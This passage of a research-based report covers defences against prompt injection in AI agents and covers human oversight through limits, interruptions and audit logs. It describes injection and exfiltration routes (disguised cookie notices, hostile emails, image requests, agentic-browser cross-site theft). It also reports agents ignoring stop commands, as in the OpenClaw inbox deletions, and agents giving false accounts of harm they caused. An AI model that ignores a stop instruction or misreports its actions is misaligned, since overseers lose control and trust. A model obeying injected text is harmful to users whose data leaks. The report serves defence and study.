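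Planning ahead is much harder when an agent works through a screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model prepare for every pop-up and failed click in advance. The average plan contained about 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 for tasks with ordinary tools. These agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard test of computer use. An attacker could also mislead them without adding a step to the plan, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice. The plan already included clicking on cookie notices, so the agent would click the advertisement and open the wrong website.

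Simplified versions of CaMeL may not work at all. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a control based on CaMeL's central idea with agents that run shell commands, and found no measurable improvement in security. It also tested Progent, which had done well in Wu and colleagues' study of email agents, and found that it reduced the agents' usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. *INFUSE* reasonably limits these conclusions to its own adaptations, but most companies would also have to adapt such a design to their own product.

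### Labels that travel with the data

Microsoft researchers have developed a more flexible design called FIDES. As Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe it, every piece of data has a label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. Anything made from several pieces takes the stricter label. If one input is untrusted, so is the result. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, a summary of both may go only to the people on both lists:

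{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

FIDES can hide untrusted text from the planning model, as CaMeL does, but the model can open it if the task requires. From then on, the software treats the model's decisions as untrusted and restricts its actions. Suppose a user asks for a summary of recent emails about a project, and one of them contains instructions to send private mail to an outsider. Once that email is in the model's context, the software blocks the model from sending mail to an external address.

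With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a widely used test of assistants that handle email, banking, travel and workplace chat. When Costa and colleagues turned off the rule checks, every design they compared, including FIDES, was open to practical attacks. The protection therefore depends on someone labelling the data and writing the rules correctly. With the rules on, FIDES completed about 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length.

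*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a later Microsoft study, argues that earlier tests measured the drawbacks of such designs unfairly. Those tests compared a secured agent that could not ask anyone for help with an unsecured one that could do anything, although in practice the unsecured agent would need approval for every consequential action. The study instead counted the tasks each agent could finish without asking anyone. With the model o3-mini, the basic agent finished 24.3%, FIDES 50.1%, and the study's new agent, Prudentia, 59.1%. Prudentia does better because it can take the rules into account when planning. By this measure, fixed limits let agents do more without the user's attention.

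Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for an email once, instead of asking them to approve each action that follows from it. If a colleague's email lists ten jobs, the user makes one decision instead of ten. This is a good use of limited attention, but it makes that decision far more important. A user who vouches for a hostile email removes the protection from everything the agent does with it. The experiments don't show how often users would make this mistake. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would answer correctly, and Anthropic's experiment gives little support for that assumption.

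Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose six design patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. In the strictest pattern, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. That could work for a shop's customer service, where the list might include finding the customer's last order, but it couldn't summarise a mailbox. The researchers doubt that any general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, and they recommend building narrower ones.

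### What people can turn on now

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is the clearest example of a fixed limit in a mass-market assistant. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. ChatGPT still has access to private data and untrusted input, but the mode closes outbound channels. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, which may be out of date. It may not show images in its ordinary answers, and it can't download files for analysis. Deep research and agent mode, which carry out long tasks for the user, are turned off.

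What Lockdown Mode leaves open depends on the account. On personal accounts, it also blocks changes made through connected apps and live access to outside services when either conflicts with its protections. In workplaces, administrators choose which apps stay available, and data can still leave through any app that can write somewhere an attacker can read. Lockdown Mode doesn't restrict Codex's network access. Personal users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, which is convenient but makes the limit depend on their judgement when it gets in their way.

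OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode. Willison welcomes it but reasonably infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief. Even with the mode on, OpenAI doesn't guarantee that data can't leak.

Google limits the agent in its Chrome browser to websites relevant to the task. CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome* reports that each task has one list of sites the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also act. Google Cloud describes the same restriction for businesses, together with an automatic reviewer partly inspired by CaMeL. The restriction probably hinders open-ended tasks, such as comparing hotels, where the best offer may be on a site that nobody foresaw. It also gives little protection within a single site. An agent that answers webmail must be able to read and act on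 the mail site, which holds both the private messages and any hostile ones.

Without such limits, an agent can undo a long-standing browser protection. The same-origin policy stops a page on one website from reading a page on another, so a recipe site can't look into an open bank account. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a University of Washington study of seven browsers with built-in agents, found that they handle this separation very differently. In the least restrictive, a malicious site that successfully injected instructions could use the agent to take content from other sites. The researchers demonstrated a full attack on one of the seven, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas.

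Microsoft's control on external mail removes untrusted input instead. A finance team that mostly exchanges internal mail may accept losing Copilot's help with outside messages, but a sales team would lose much of its reason to have Copilot. The control applies to email, so hostile text could still arrive through a web page.

Sandboxes are most common in coding agents. Codex can't look up documentation online from inside its sandbox unless a developer turns on network access. The developer can restrict that access to a list of approved sites, and OpenAI marks the setting with an "Elevated Risk" label. Every such exception may also give an attacker a way to get data out. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits outgoing email, where an injected instruction could make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message.

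Applying the principle of least privilege often needs no new technology. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid login doesn't determine which actions an agent may take. The office manager's login can read, send and delete mail, but an assistant that only writes summaries needs only to read it. If the assistant has a read-only account, no instruction in a newsletter can make it delete anything, though it also can't file messages or send the manager's replies. Even after seeing Anthropic's results for auto mode, Willison wanted to find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

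### How a fixed limit fails

Fixed limits hold when nobody is watching only if they work as intended, and the sandbox in ReLeak reportedly did not. CaMeL has a subtler fault. Its software can miss that a value depends on untrusted data when the data affected only which branch of the program ran, so the value wrongly keeps its trusted label. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits this fault.

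A limit can also work perfectly and still cover too little, as Microsoft's image restriction did in EchoLeak. Engineers can at least list the routes by which data can leave a system, test each one and close any they find open, which they can't do with every way of wording a hostile email.

Better engineering won't entirely prevent the loss of usefulness, because the trade-off that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe applies to fixed rules too. An assistant that may write only to existing contacts can't answer a new client, but it can still send a confidential file to an existing client whose account has been hijacked by a criminal.

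The most important gap in fixed limits is that they restrict what the assistant does but not what its reader believes. Suppose the office manager's assistant has no outbound channel, and a hostile email makes its summary report that a supplier has new bank details. No data leaves and no tool runs, so the software has nothing to block. The manager then changes the details and pays a criminal. OpenAI warns that Lockdown Mode doesn't prevent wrong answers, and Meta says the Rule of Two doesn't prevent misinformation.

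Designs that fix the plan in advance have the same weakness. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to their boss. A malicious calendar entry can't change the recipient or add another email, but it can change the message's content. The assistant can therefore follow its plan and still send the boss a false schedule from the user's account.

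David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises designers to plan for this residual risk by reducing both the likelihood of injection and the damage it can do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it. The office manager should therefore assume that a malicious email will eventually succeed and consider what it could then do. If the assistant has a read-only account and no outbound channel, the worst result is a false summary. That is tolerable when the manager is deciding which newsletters to skip, but payment details should come from the company's own supplier records.

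## Can people step in, or find out afterwards?

When no fixed limit applies and no approval prompt appears, people can still interrupt the assistant while it works, or read its records afterwards and repair what they can. Interrupting works only if someone notices the problem in time, and the harmful step will be in the records only if software logged it.

### Who interrupts, and why

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best data on interruptions, mostly from Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts.

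Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking each action and instead watch for trouble. It argues that people need to be able to intervene when it matters, and that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

This is plausible, but the figures don't show that experienced users catch more harmful actions. Users interrupted most often to correct Claude or give it missing technical context (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but Anthropic doesn't count them separately. It also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. A better test would plant a dangerous action in an unsupervised task, as Anthropic later did with approval prompts, and measure how often users stopped it.

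Someone also has to be watching to step in. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, but 40.2% said they let agents run with little monitoring (respondents could choose both). The median turn in Anthropic's data lasted about 45 seconds, and many turns therefore end before a user has looked up from another task. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

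Claude also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. This helps when a request is unclear, but it probably helps less against an injected instruction, which can be clear.

### Three minutes in a real inbox

In February 2026, an AI agent began deleting the email of Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that Yue ran on a Mac mini at home and could message from her phone. After it had worked well on a small test inbox, she tried it on her real one and asked what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

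Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands to move old messages to the trash. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she lost hundreds of emails and quotes her calling it a "rookie mistake".

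No attacker was involved. According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which shortens long conversations and can also make auto mode lose a limit the user set. Her instruction to wait disappeared in the process. Zhong and colleagues found the same cause in 28 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files. In 38, the model ignored an instruction, even though it sometimes acknowledged having it. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it can't follow one that is no longer in its context. OpenClaw has a memory file whose contents survive compaction, Tom's Hardware notes, but the model could still ignore a rule saved there.

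Yue's requests to stop had a similar weakness, because they were messages to the agent. Shutting the program down on the computer didn't require the agent's cooperation. In a case study of OpenClaw, Singapore's technology regulator IMDA recommends putting the stop switch in a separate system that the agent can't tamper with. With such a switch in a phone app, Yue could have stopped the agent without running to the computer.

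Yue was in a better position than most people would be during an attack. She was an expert, she was watching the conversation, and the agent's commands were on her screen. Even so, the deletions continued for at least three minutes after her first question.

### How much can an interruption save?

An interruption prevents all of the harm only if:

time to notice + time to stop the agent < time until the harm begins

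If the harm builds up gradually, stopping the agent late can still limit it. If an agent deletes 200 messages a minute from an inbox of 1,000, a user who stops it after three minutes keeps 400. But if the agent sends the contents of a confidential file in one web request, the transfer may take less than a second, and stopping the agent three minutes later saves nothing. In EchoLeak, the employee had no time to intervene.

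Whether people can repair the damage afterwards depends on what the agent did:

| Harm | What people can do afterwards |
|---|---|
| A file moved to the wrong folder | Move it back |
| An email moved to the trash | Restore it before the mail service empties the trash |
| A file overwritten | Restore an earlier copy, if there is one |
| A password leaked | Change it, though someone may already have used it |
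| A confidential document leaked | Limit the consequences, but not make the recipient forget it |

Yue's emails belonged in the second row, so she had a chance of recovering them.

Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions in a sample of nearly a million tool calls were irreversible. Claude classified each call from its context, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can test and review changes before releasing them. The estimate may miss some leaks, because a web request that carries stolen data could look like an ordinary page visit.

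The damage is often hard or impossible to undo. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks whose outcome Zhong and colleagues could determine, 40% caused permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to reverse.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that makes more changes reversible. It holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them, and keeps snapshots so the agent can undo its own mistakes. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes stayed in the separate layer, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and needed less input from users.

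Reviewing a set of changes is a better use of a person's attention than approving hundreds of commands, although a tired user could still accept a bad set. Rejecting changes can't reverse a leak, so YoloFS controls access to sensitive files before the agent reads them, which can mean asking the user.

### What an investigator would need

Suppose the office manager's assistant obeyed the newsletter and sent the contents of the other thirty-nine messages to a stranger. To reconstruct this, an investigator would need records of:

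- every item the software retrieved, with its sender and time of arrival, including items the answer didn't cite;
- the text the model received, because some of it may be invisible in the mail program;
- every tool call, with its exact inputs and result, and whether a person, a rule or an automatic reviewer allowed it;
- every outbound request, including requests for images, with the full address and the computer that made it;
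- an identifier that links all of these to the manager's original question.

The full addresses may contain the stolen data, so a log that records them can hold private information. Google's guidance on secure agents recommends recording inputs, tool calls and outputs, and warns that operators must protect those records.

The agent's own account is an unreliable way to find out about harm afterwards. In cases where Zhong and colleagues knew how the agent had reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had happened 68% of the time and gave a false account 11% of the time. In one report, an agent erased a file and immediately afterwards said that no problems had occurred.

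### What customers can see now

Microsoft automatically records Copilot activity for organisations that have auditing turned on. Each record shows who used Copilot and when, and lists the files, emails and other items it accessed. For each item, the record can include an identifier, a sensitivity label, and whether Copilot read, created or changed it. An investigator could use an email's identifier to find the message and its sender, unless someone had permanently deleted it. These records should be more useful than the sources shown beside an answer, which didn't include the hostile email in EchoLeak.

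The record also has a field for whether Microsoft's software detected an injected instruction in an item. This field helps investigators find attacks the software recognised, but a successful attack may well be one it missed, as happened in EchoLeak and ReLeak. An investigator who searched only for flagged items could overlook the email that carried the attack.

The audit record doesn't contain the conversation. TechInformed quotes Microsoft's guide for investigators, which directs them to separate compliance tools for the text of prompts and responses. For agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft says the audit log holds only a transcript's identifier, and another tool "attempts to retrieve" the text. The text, if available, might show an image address in an answer. But the common fields Microsoft lists for its audit records don't include outbound requests, so an investigator would need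 another source to confirm that data had left.

OpenAI describes logs of Codex activity that organisations can use alongside its sandbox controls, as Salerno and colleagues note. It has also proposed giving users a ledger of an agent's actions, which they could check without approving each step. Google's guidance describes what the operator of an agent should record, but doesn't guarantee that a Gemini customer can see those records. Anthropic's Claude Code supports OpenTelemetry, a common format for activity data, so a company can collect records in its own monitoring system.

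In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% of respondents wanted persistent information or audit logs. But 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skip reading an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Most people will probably open a log only after something makes them suspicious.

### A gap in Copilot's records

Even a well-designed log can be incomplete. In July 2025, a researcher at the security company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes used a file without the access appearing in the audit log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* reports that users could also cause this deliberately. A dishonest employee could therefore have read a sensitive file through Copilot without leaving the usual record.

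Microsoft fixed the fault by August. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) says the gap undermined the credibility of the audit system. That is fair, because a log that omits someone's actions looks the same as a log of someone who did nothing. According to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, Microsoft did not notify customers. Pistachio's title says the same. A customer who didn't follow security news could have kept treating the older records as complete.

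Records also expire. Microsoft keeps its pay-as-you-go audit logs of other companies' AI applications for 180 days. If an organisation kept its Copilot records for the same period, it would have had none from before 6 June when Cato announced ReLeak on 3 December 2026, so it could not have used them to check for an attack in May.

### Leaks that never cross the customer's network

Companies often look for data theft in their own network traffic. They can do this when an employee's computer makes the outbound request, as in EchoLeak, because the company's equipment can record the connection for later examination, though it may look ordinary.

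When the assistant opens a web page from the vendor's servers, the employee's computer communicates only with the vendor. Only the usual encrypted connection is visible on the company's network, while the stolen data travels from the vendor's data centre to the attacker. ShadowLeak, a since-repaired flaw in ChatGPT's deep research feature that the security firm Radware disclosed in 2025, worked this way. In one of the ReLeak attacks, the data left when Microsoft's background software processed a file. In such cases, the customer depends on the vendor to record the request and share what it finds.

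### What is "no evidence of exploitation" worth?

The value of such a statement depends on whether the people who looked could have seen an attack. Let *p* be the chance, before anyone looks, that attackers used a flaw, and let *d* be the chance that the search would have found signs of it. If the search finds nothing, and would never raise a false alarm, the chance that attackers used the flaw anyway is:

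*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose *p* is 10%. If the search would have caught nine attacks in ten, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. If it would have caught one in ten, the chance falls only to about 9%. If the necessary records never existed, *d* is zero and the chance stays at 10%.

For an employee targeted by EchoLeak, *d* was close to zero. It could be higher for a customer with complete audit records and network logs. It is usually highest for the vendor, but the vendor also has the most to lose from finding something. The vendor's statement would be more convincing if it explained which records it searched, how far back they went, and whether they included outbound requests.

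Among the known incidents where Zhong and colleagues could tell when users became aware of the harm, users noticed immediately in 83%, later in 10% and never in 8%. In the unnoticed cases, the agent had typically leaked a password or key without any visible sign, and the public knows about these cases from security researchers. Yue's case became famous because she watched her messages disappear. Public reports therefore probably undercount leaks much more than deletions.
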